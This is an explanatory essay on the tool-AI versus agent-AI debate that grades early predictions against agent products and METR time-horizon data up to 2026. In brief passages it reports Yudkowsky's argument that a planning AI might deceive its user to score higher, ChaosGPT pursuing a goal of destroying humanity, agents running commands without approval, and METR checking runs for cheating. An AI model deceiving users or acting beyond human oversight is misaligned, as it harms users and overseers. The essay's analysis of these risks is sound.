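# Tool AI versus agent AI: which predictions held up by 2026

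## The debate and the ideas it used

Tool AI and agent AI are two designs for advanced artificial intelligence. A tool AI computes and displays information or plans, and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. A navigation app that draws a route is a tool, and a self-driving car that follows the route is an agent. Since 2011, writers on the risks of AI have argued over whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent, because the answer affects how dangerous it would be and what safety research should study.

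The argument began after people repeatedly asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's heads, set out the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and would act to maximize that score. Humans would be unable to stop it, so its builders would have to get the rule right beforehand. Karnofsky thought this case skipped a step, because nobody had shown that the AGI needed to act at all.

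### Google Maps and the last line of a program

He had first argued this a year earlier, in a phone call and six weeks of email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. The record of that exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains most of the ideas that later writers debated.

Karnofsky's example of tool AI was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the program gives directions and shows the route on a map. A user who dislikes the route can add a constraint, such as a particular road, and get a new one. The program does not drive the car. Karnofsky imagined an AGI that would work the same way. A user might enter a much larger goal (his example was "become powerful") and get a plan to read.

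On 18 May 2011 he wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, which is a program in outline that no computer could run as it stands. In plain words the lines do this:

1. Take the user's request and turn it into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed a routine about as good as a human at understanding what a speaker wants.
2. Go through a fixed list of all possible actions, one at a time.
3. For each action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data. This is the `prediction_function`, the only part that Karnofsky thought had to exceed what humans and computers could already do.
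4. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function from the first line.
5. If the score beats the best so far, keep this action as the new leader.
6. When the list runs out, report the leading action. The report breaks the plan into parts and shows what the program predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

Write A for the list of actions, D for the data, f for the prediction function and U for the utility function. Lines one to five then compute a single thing:

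`best action = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D))`

In Karnofsky's 2012 essay, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky also wrote a six-line version of the tool, in which "argmax" means the action that gives the highest score and the sixth line displays the result. He never wrote an agent version, but anyone can produce one by changing "report" to "execute" in the sixth line.

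A tool of this kind is instructed only to work out what would raise the score and show the answer, not to raise the score in the world. Karnofsky therefore thought it a category error to speak of the tool "wanting" anything, and he saw no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive. As he said himself, this depends on programmers being able to separate the calculating step from the acting step, which he believed they could do in nearly all the software of the time.

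Tallinn answered that the last line would be easy to change. Someone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out each answer. In his example, the program queries the system for which packets of data to send to the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When he asked Karnofsky whether such an extension would be easy, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely." Tallinn also expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human instruction. He distrusted the third line as well, because a function able to predict the effects of any action would have to be enormously capable, and calling it a function did not prove that running it had no side effects.

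Karnofsky worried more about the user. He granted that the system he imagined would be extremely dangerous in the hands of someone greedy or malicious, but he thought that a person who had one would ask it for weapons or cures before letting it act on its own.

Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the phone call and doubted the way the question was framed. He suggested that research at a company such as Google might change everyone's opinion of what intelligent systems are like, and that the institute's categories of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI might not apply to what happened.

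### Oracles, predictors and two meanings of "agent"

The debate also uses the terms "oracle" and "predictor". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A predictor is a model trained to predict data, such as the next word in a text, the shape of a protein or tomorrow's weather. In Karnofsky's program, the predictor is the third line, one component of the tool.

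Writers disagreed about whether a tool is a kind of oracle, and Karnofsky changed his own usage. In 2011 he described his Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle, but by 2012 he wanted to keep the two separate. The oracles he had read about were agents with goals, whose builders either locked them in a "box" or tried to give them the goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had no goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the word more broadly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an oracle could be either a goalless tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

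Grace's guide comes close to identifying the cause of this confusion by placing AI systems on two scales. These are goal-directedness, or how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight, or how much control people keep over what it does. A system can have little oversight without being goal-directed. Grace imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books all day, without supervision and without steering toward any outcome. Karnofsky's tool is at the safe end of both scales, since a person takes every action and the software has no goals. So when someone says that tools became agents, they may mean that software started to act without a person or that it acquired goals, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

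### Who else took part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He mainly criticized the step in which a tool AI reports its plan to the user. To explain a plan, a system has to model the reader and choose among possible explanations, and somebody must specify what makes one explanation better than another. He also denied that software normally waits for approval. A car, for example, adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's permission. Yudkowsky had argued earlier, in a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, that even answering questions requires goals, because the system must decide what to find out and how to think.

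Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the first objection. A superintelligent system's best plan would probably be a long series of obscure steps (fund this laboratory, email that politician), so a person choosing between plans would have to rely on summaries. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries is nearly the whole problem, and that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he also argued that a very intelligent tool is its owner's most useful resource, so for almost any goal, the best plan it could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

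Bostrom's 2014 book sorted advanced AI into "castes". Besides oracles and tools, these included genies, which carry out one command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own. He thought each caste could more or less imitate the others, and that ranking them by safety was less straightforward than it looked.

The most direct argument against tool AI as a lasting arrangement came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written in 2016 and expanded since. Gwern argued that agents would beat tools in the market, because having a person approve each step slows the system down and customers want results rather than advice on how to get them. Agents would also be more intelligent, Gwern argued, because a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments learns better than one that cannot.

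Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the choice itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers studying superintelligence had based their picture of AI on an idealised model of human decision makers. He instead proposed the AI services model, in which advanced AI consists of many systems doing bounded tasks and agents are one product among others. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had spent months discussing the idea with Drexler, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions.

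### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence now comes from language models, which developers do not make the way Karnofsky expected. He thought programmers would work out how humans predict things and then run the same method on better hardware. Instead, programmers write a training procedure that produces the method.

The first stage is prediction. Developers collect an enormous quantity of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty:

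`loss = −log p(actual next token, given all the earlier tokens)`

The loss is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then slightly changes all the adjustable numbers in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

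A language model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice the text suggests, including the voice of someone pursuing a goal. Gwern wrote that one old worry about tools had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, turned out to imitate agents well after only this kind of training.

Developers then train the model further. They usually begin with examples of good answers, which is still training by prediction. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces its own answer and receives a score, or reward. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. The training program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. To train a model for agent work, developers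 let it attempt a whole task over many steps and reward it at the end.

The first stage of training scores the model on whether it correctly predicts existing text, while the second favours outputs for what they achieve. Nearly every chatbot on sale has been through both stages, so "predictor" describes how such a model began better than it describes the finished product.

### How an agent loop runs

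A trained language model only outputs text. To make it act, developers add a wrapper, which is ordinary software that gives the model a goal, executes the actions it outputs and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the wrapper of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The wrapper sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available actions (running a command, searching the web), some facts about the user's computer and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for an action, which here might be a command that displays the README. The wrapper runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model may then request an edit, which the wrapper carries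 out in the same way. The loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request, until the model returns a message with no action in it. The user can then reply, and in Bolin's example complains that something is missing from the diagram.

Programmers refer to each of these actions as a "tool call", which can be confusing. A tool in this sense is a program that an agent uses, and a system that makes tool calls by itself is an agent AI.

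The counterpart to Karnofsky's sixth line is in the wrapper. The same model can sit behind a chat window, where a person reads the suggested command and decides whether to type it, or inside a loop that runs the command immediately. Some setups fall in between. Codex's prompt, for example, includes instructions on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. This puts a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out a step before it takes effect. Counterparts to the first five lines are harder to find, because a language model has no list of all possible actions and no separate utility function that a programmer could read. Whatever calculation picks the next command happens inside the network.

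## How to turn the arguments into gradable predictions

Few of the writers in this debate set out to make forecasts. Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend a charity, and Yudkowsky was defending that charity. To judge who was right, a grader first has to extract predictions from their arguments, and the verdict can depend on how the grader does this. For example, one sentence Karnofsky published in 2012 looks correct if the grading period ends with 2022 but wrong if it runs through 2026.

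The procedure below makes these choices explicit. The order of the steps matters because someone who looks at the outcome first can nearly always interpret the claim to fit it.

1. Find the original sentence and the date when the author wrote it.
2. Separate what the author expected to happen from what the author wanted people to do.
3. Note any conditions the author attached.
4. Fix the meaning of the main terms, using the author's own definitions where they exist.
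5. Decide which evidence would count for the claim and which against it, before looking at any.
6. Grade the claim at more than one date.

Each claim gets one of four grades. A claim has held if the evidence chosen in step 5 matches the prediction. It has partly held if one part came true and another did not, or if it came true only in some fields. It has failed if its conditions were met but the evidence went against it. It is undecided if its conditions were never met or the evidence does not exist yet.

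### Finding the sentence and its date

Even careful writers make mistakes in the first step. Gwern dates Karnofsky's post to May 2013, but it appeared on 11 May 2012. Gwern also ends the quotation at "how AGI will work", omitting the two reasons Karnofsky gave in the same sentence. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a forum post written to grade the same prediction, cuts the sentence at the same place.

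Gwern has expanded his essay since 2016. It cites research from as late as 2022, and its remark about GPT-3 cannot be older than 2020. The main argument can safely be dated to 2016, but individual sentences may be later.

The record of the 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn is a paraphrase that both men edited, so the emails that followed are a better source for exact words. Two days after the call, Karnofsky asked why Tallinn's edit had dropped a statement about preventing any jump to superhuman AI too fast for people to react to, and Tallinn offered new wording.

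### Ten claims

The table lists ten claims that cover most of the dispute. None of the quotations contains a deadline.

| No. | Claim in plain words | Author and year | Quotation | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI will most likely work as a tool | Karnofsky, 2012 | "it ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work" | Programmers can separate calculating from acting |
| 2 | Turning a predictor into an agent takes little work | Tallinn, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011 | "just a matter of connecting a trivial 'master' program to it" | Someone has built a powerful predictor |
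| 3 | Sensible people will not want to do that | Karnofsky, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011 | "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person" | Leaves out reckless and malicious people |
| 4 | The market will prefer agents | Gwern, 2016 | "Agent AIs to systematically be preferred over Tool AIs" | Agents are not "considerably worse" |
| 5 | People with computers will surpass human ability before computers do so alone | Karnofsky, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011 | "a human-computer team to surpass human ability before a computer does so" | None: he meant any field |
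| 6 | People who check an AI's work will stop being useful | Gwern, 2016 | "not much point to keeping the human in the loop at all" | AI keeps improving |
| 7 | Being able to act makes an AI more intelligent | Gwern, 2016 | "any Tool AI benefits from agentiness" | Enough data and computing power |
| 8 | A very capable predictor can be free of goals | Karnofsky, 2012 | "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind" | Its builders set it up as a tool |
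| 9 | Advanced AI can come as many services | Drexler, 2019 | "Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence" | Agents are one product among others |
| 10 | Tools are safer than agents | Karnofsky, 2012 | "far more safe than an AGI running in agent mode" | The user is not greedy or malicious |

Gwern wrote that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once (for example, if someone hacked a whole fleet of drones) could slow or stop the adoption of agents. So if a law requires a doctor to approve every prescription, a hospital that uses AI only for advice is not evidence against claim 4.

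In claim 3, Karnofsky was writing about connecting a car to Google Maps so that the program would drive it, which he compared to connecting a powerful AI to the world. A grader who quotes only the eight words could mistake them for a general forecast about programmers.

Claim 9 quotes Drexler's subtitle, which describes a form that general intelligence could take without predicting that this form will win. In his reading list, Gwern summarizes the same report as arguing that "narrow-domain tool AI will nevertheless win out economically", a stronger claim that is much easier to test. Readers still disagree about how well the report has held up. Drexler reviewed it himself in 2023, and the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo have argued about it.

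### Common errors

Claim 6 is hard to grade because it has no date. Gwern wrote that "at some point" the human in the loop would stop being worth keeping. If people still improve on the AI's work in 2026, a defender can say that point has not come yet, and could say the same in 2050. The claim becomes gradable if we pick some fields and a year, then check whether adding a person still improves the results. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team. The human players once added a lot by choosing among the program's suggested moves, but from around 2007, Gwern says, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit.

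Claim 5 has no date either, but it can be proven wrong because it predicts an order. It fails in any field where a computer working alone surpassed people before any team did.

Another error is to change what a word means after the result is known. If "tool" is stretched to cover everything useful, for example, no result can count against tool AI. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) lists software that never asks permission, including factory robots, programs that trade shares within microseconds, and the part of a computer that allocates memory. A factory robot is a tool in everyday speech but not under Karnofsky's definition, since it does not display information and wait for a person. A robot that repeats one fixed movement hardly fits his definition of an agent either, which requires a system to act so as to maximize some score. Both sides can therefore count the robot as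 support for their view after the fact. They can do the same with OpenAI's Codex, because programmers use it as a tool but it runs commands by itself, as an agent would.

Yudkowsky complained about a related habit in the comments below his reply. In what he called "reference class tennis", each side picks past cases that suit it and insists that the new case must turn out the same way. He thought Karnofsky was doing this with Google Maps. Karnofsky answered that they disagreed about how useful such comparisons are. Choosing the evidence in advance stops people from switching to a more favorable comparison after they see the results, though it does not show which comparison is right.

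Graders also wrongly give credit for points that nobody disputed. Companies did begin racing to build agents, but Karnofsky had considered the argument that people would build them to gain power over rival teams in his 2012 post, and he did not deny that they might. He replied that even if the argument was correct, it called for a different response from the institute's. Someone reckless enough to release an agent for that reason would not stop to use the institute's safety theory, so he thought the right response was security measures that kept people from launching unsafe agents. The race is evidence against him only if it also shows that tools were not the normal form of advanced AI.

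Gwern's argument about intelligence also includes a claim that experiments could do little to disprove. This is the "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool, because an agent that chooses only to communicate is a tool. The claim is nearly true by definition, although Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting. Gwern's further claim that the best tool will probably be worse than the best agent, and possibly much worse, is the one worth grading.

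The last common error is to read an argument about danger as a forecast about products. Yudkowsky's reply is mostly about why a program that plans and explains would be hard to make safe. If the program scores its answers by how well things turn out for the user, it may tell the user something false because the user's reaction leads to the highest-scoring outcome. Yudkowsky said he was not calling any particular failure certain. His argument can't be graded by how well agents sell or whether a chatbot is polite.

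A commenter on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* discussed a story that a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute had used, in which Mickey Mouse programs a broom to maximize the probability that a cauldron is full, and the broom floods the room. The commenter argued that if the story were basically right, GPT-4 should already be failing by taking instructions too literally, and mostly it was not. The commenter considered the defence that such problems begin only with superintelligent agents, but was not persuaded, because the story is about the difficulty of giving any general system a common-sense goal. The challenge is reasonable, but it can grade the story as a prediction only if the researcher expected the problem to appear in a system as weak as GPT-4, and in one that nobody had built to maximize a hand-written score.

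### Grading Karnofsky's "default picture"

Claim 1 is a good example because it is early, clear and famous. Karnofsky said he believed a tool-AGI was possible and added that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". His first two reasons were that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and that software kept becoming better than humans at answering questions in surprising new areas. He gave a third reason and said he was "not highly confident" only about that one. It seemed to him that intelligence by its nature involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

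The sentence is a forecast because it concerns what people should expect, though the word "ought" makes it look like advice. The advice comes just afterwards, where Karnofsky suggests that programmers can leave out the instructions that execute an action. Developers who ignored that suggestion did not prove it wrong. He also attached a condition, since he accepted that some routes to AGI might rule out a tool mode. His example was copying and improving a human mind without understanding how it works.

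The term "AGI" is difficult to define. If it means a machine vastly more intelligent than humans, as in Karnofsky's post, a grader has to mark the claim "undecided" at both dates, and the claim can't be tested until superintelligence arrives. It is more useful to test the claim against the most capable general-purpose systems at each date, which are the nearest thing to AGI that anyone could examine.

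The grade depends on what developers train and sell their most advanced systems to do. The claim holds if those systems give information and leave the actions to people, even if some laboratories are experimenting with agents. It partly holds if developers sell systems that act, but only for a few narrow jobs. It fails if carrying out tasks is one of the main things developers train and sell their best systems to do. The number of users does not decide the grade, because Karnofsky was predicting how the most advanced AI would work, not which kind would be most popular.

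At the end of 2022 the best-known general-purpose system was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released on 30 November. It answered questions that users typed, but it could not search the web, run code or send an email, so the user had to take any further action. Systems that took actions already existed, such as share-trading programs and Google's PaLM-SayCan, a research project in which a language model chose a robot's actions. None of these was a leading general-purpose product, so the grade for 2022 is "held".

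Karnofsky deserves credit for this because the institute he was criticizing had assumed that AGI would be an agent. His reasoning held up less well than his conclusion, since ChatGPT did not work like the program he had outlined.

The grade began to look doubtful within months. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, published on 8 April 2023, credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom", but judged that Gwern's prediction seemed to be winning because people were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

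By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all training their most capable models to carry out long tasks and selling them for that purpose, in products such as Codex. The prediction is therefore graded as failed for 2026.

There are two serious objections to that grade. One is that Karnofsky's first reason is still true, since anyone can run the same models in a chat window where they only give advice. Someone who thinks this reason was central to his claim could fairly choose "partly held". But if the claim means only that AI *can* run as a tool, it would be true even if nobody ran it that way, and it would no longer describe how AGI "will work".

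The other objection comes from a comment Karnofsky left under Yudkowsky's reply. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, to show how a tool approach might work. Programmers would have the system calculate a plan and print it in readable form. People would question the system about the plan's effects, adjust the program until the plan looked safe, and carry it out by other means. They would repeat this until they were confident the system reliably produced good plans, "at which point more automation may be called for."

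Karnofsky did not expect people to approve every step forever. He expected further automation to depend on confidence that the system was safe. The order of events from 2022 to 2026 resembles his sequence, since chatbots came first and gained the power to act later. This is the best defence of his prediction, but it does not change the grade, because developers could equally have added automation to meet customer demand.

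### What Karnofsky changed his mind about in 2016

Karnofsky did give up the tool–agent argument, but on narrower grounds than some people suggest when they treat the question as closed because of it. His short account, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), mentions tools and agents only once. He had noticed that few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI risk, and had guessed that they had strong reasons. The tool–agent distinction had seemed a strong candidate for such a reason, but he no longer believed that the experts had a strong reason at all.

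The full document is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell. In it, Karnofsky says his most important change was in how he interpreted the experts' silence. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to think that their colleagues mostly lacked interest in the risks, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but they received it much better than that. He also saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like his tool–agent argument, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all.

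This is a change of mind about what experts thought, and it is weak evidence about how AI would work, because an argument can be correct even if no expert uses it.

The document's technical reasons are more relevant to the forecast. Karnofsky had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning. He now thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He also thought both methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He had known about these possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

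His emails from 2011 show how much his views had changed. He told Tallinn that trial and error could produce a superhuman chess player, because programmers can simulate chess perfectly. But he found it hard to imagine the same process producing an AGI, because that would seem to need a perfect simulation of the whole world. He believed that even in chess, people had mostly worked out the right method themselves.

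Karnofsky changed his mind only in part. He gave up his confidence that tools would be easy to build and easy to understand, and his belief that the distinction explained why experts were not worried. He wrote that he was not saying the tool approach had "no potential", only that he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. He does not say anywhere in his discussion of the change that AGI will be an agent, or that a working tool would be no safer than an agent.

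None of this changes the grade of the 2012 sentence, which depends on what happened, not on whether its author still believed it. The 2016 document also contains new predictions, and their record is mixed. Karnofsky was right to worry about transparency, since nobody can just look inside a language model and see why it chose a word or a command. His suggestion that agents might be easier to build than tools held up less well. Training on text produced a very useful question-answerer in 2022, but general-purpose agents that people could rely on for long tasks took several more years.

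## Were tools turned into agents?

Claims 2 and 3 both come from the emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn. On 13 May 2011 Tallinn described an oracle that could work out how to improve its own code but had a protective mechanism that stopped it from making the changes. Karnofsky asked why it would need one, since the program he had in mind only calculated a prediction and printed it. Tallinn accepted this two days later, but he still saw a danger. He wrote that connecting a "trivial 'master' program" to the oracle would turn it into "a powerful optimizer", whatever had kept it passive before. Such a system pushes the world toward whatever target the master program contains.

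Karnofsky replied the same day with his Google Maps comparison, in which hooking up a master is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

On 26 May he partly conceded "easy": adding such a loop was probably trivial, and he doubted only how much it could achieve, since a program that just sends packets of data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. He still disputed "tempting". In June he predicted that development teams would ask an early AGI for ways to improve itself, but would be unlikely to give it an open-ended task with full authority to act. He wrote that people connect software to something that acts only when they are "very confident in the safety of doing so".

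The exchange ended with probabilities, which are rare in this debate. Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be a tool, that running it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn gave the same scenario less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Nobody can score those numbers before an AGI exists, but a grader can test the argument about the master program on weaker systems, with three questions:

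1. **Was it tempting?** Karnofsky was wrong if sensible, well-meaning people connected general-purpose models to programs that act, without first having strong evidence that this was safe.
2. **Was it easy?** Tallinn was right if a short program around a model trained only to predict was enough to get long tasks done.
3. **Did it work?** The answer is yes if the resulting systems finish jobs that take a skilled person hours, with nobody approving each step.

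### From GPT-3 to AutoGPT

OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Within weeks, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run a computer by itself. Google later gave its chatbot LaMDA access to live information from the internet, and a start-up called Adept set out to build only agents. In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services.

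The best-known experiment, AutoGPT, appeared at the end of that month, about two weeks after GPT-4. The user typed in a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT sent these to GPT-4 with a list of commands, such as searching the web or writing a file. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format with a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command. AutoGPT ran the command, stored the result and prompted GPT-4 for the next one. By default it waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous mode" ran them without approval. BabyAGI, which followed within days, had just over a hundred lines of code. It used one prompt to carry out the next task on a list, another to add new tasks and a third to put the list in order.

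These programs were very close to what Tallinn had described twelve years earlier, and they were immediately popular. More than 100,000 people bookmarked AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month. One user gave a copy called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. The many users who asked AutoGPT to research a product or write a program are better evidence against Karnofsky's claim than ChaosGPT is, because he had excluded reckless and malicious people from it.

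Few users got what they asked for. AutoGPT often repeated searches, or spent its time on preparations without starting the task.

### Why the wrappers stalled

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that any wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then:

`P(success) = p^n`

If an agent is 99% reliable at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 95% reliability the chance is about 0.6%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%. An agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps at 95%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, so an improvement that a chatbot user would hardly notice can make an agent useful.

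The formula understates the success rate of an agent that can repair its mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. GPT-4 was bad at repairing its mistakes. A wrapper feeds each output back into the prompt, and a model trained to continue text tends to build on an earlier mistake as if it were correct.

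The wrappers also drifted from the user's goals. AutoGPT repeated those goals in every prompt, but the standard version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for a full record of a long job. The model then chose its next step from an incomplete record of what it had tried, and it could end up working on a subtask it had invented instead of the original request.

People were giving AutoGPT jobs that would take a person hours or days. Later measurements suggest that GPT-4, the model behind it, fell far short of this. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes, up from about nine seconds for GPT-3.

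### Training models to act

Better wrappers helped somewhat, but developers also changed the models. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to request actions in a format ordinary software could read, which made garbled commands less common. Developers then applied reinforcement learning to longer tasks. This can teach a model to recover from errors, because it trains on transcripts that contain its own mistakes and is rewarded only if it succeeds despite them.

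The gains were largest where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which the companies had deliberately targeted. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setup, but says it had only about a year of earlier data, too little to be sure.

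Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of this training from that of larger and better predictors, since developers improved both at once. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation METR, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The 2023 wrappers lacked reliability and the ability to recover from mistakes. Claim 7 covers whether training to act also made the models better thinkers.

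### The agents on sale at the end of 2025

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were available to the public on 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models, and kept those that met all four of their criteria for agency:

- **Autonomy:** the agent does most of the work without continuous input from the user.
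- **Goal complexity:** it accepts a high-level task and reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself.
- **Effects on its environment:** it can change things on a computer and choose which tools to use.
- **Generality:** it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

The agent also had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. It had to either attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields of information for each agent.

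Of the 30 agents, 24 came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT and the search product Perplexity are the most literal cases of tools becoming agents. Both answered questions when they launched in 2022, and their makers later added the ability to act. Apart from the leading AI companies and developers in China, most developers built their agents around GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so often one company trained the model and another wrote the master program.

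Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. The 12 chat products mostly ran at levels 1 to 3. The five browser agents, which click and type on web pages, ran at levels 4 and 5. The 13 business products were at level 1 or 2 while a customer was setting them up, but often at levels 3 to 5 once they were running. Some of these start when an email arrives or a database changes, then work without human involvement. ChatGPT Agent alone ranged from level 2 to level 4, and it asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

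Browser agents are also relevant to Karnofsky's doubt about programs that only send packets of data. They fill in forms, place orders and book travel by sending packets, and the advertising for seven of the 30 agents emphasised this kind of work.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents for the index and did not test how the agents behaved. They also set out to find agents, so their figures don't measure what share of AI products are agents or how many people use them.

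### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of whether the agents work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then connects a model to a wrapper, runs it six times on each task and checks for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

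`P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

The time horizon is h, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it runs. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would.

Bloom and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled guessing in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software work were much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty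 and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing fast but had become harder to measure.

| Date | Model | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | Bloom and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
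| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |

Taken at face value, the table shows nearly four doublings in 11 months.

The direction of the trend is much more certain than any single number in it. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

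The same multiple is also harder to achieve from some starting horizons than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as their length increases from 2 minutes to 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid progress after GPT-4 was in this easier range, but the growth since March 2025 was not.

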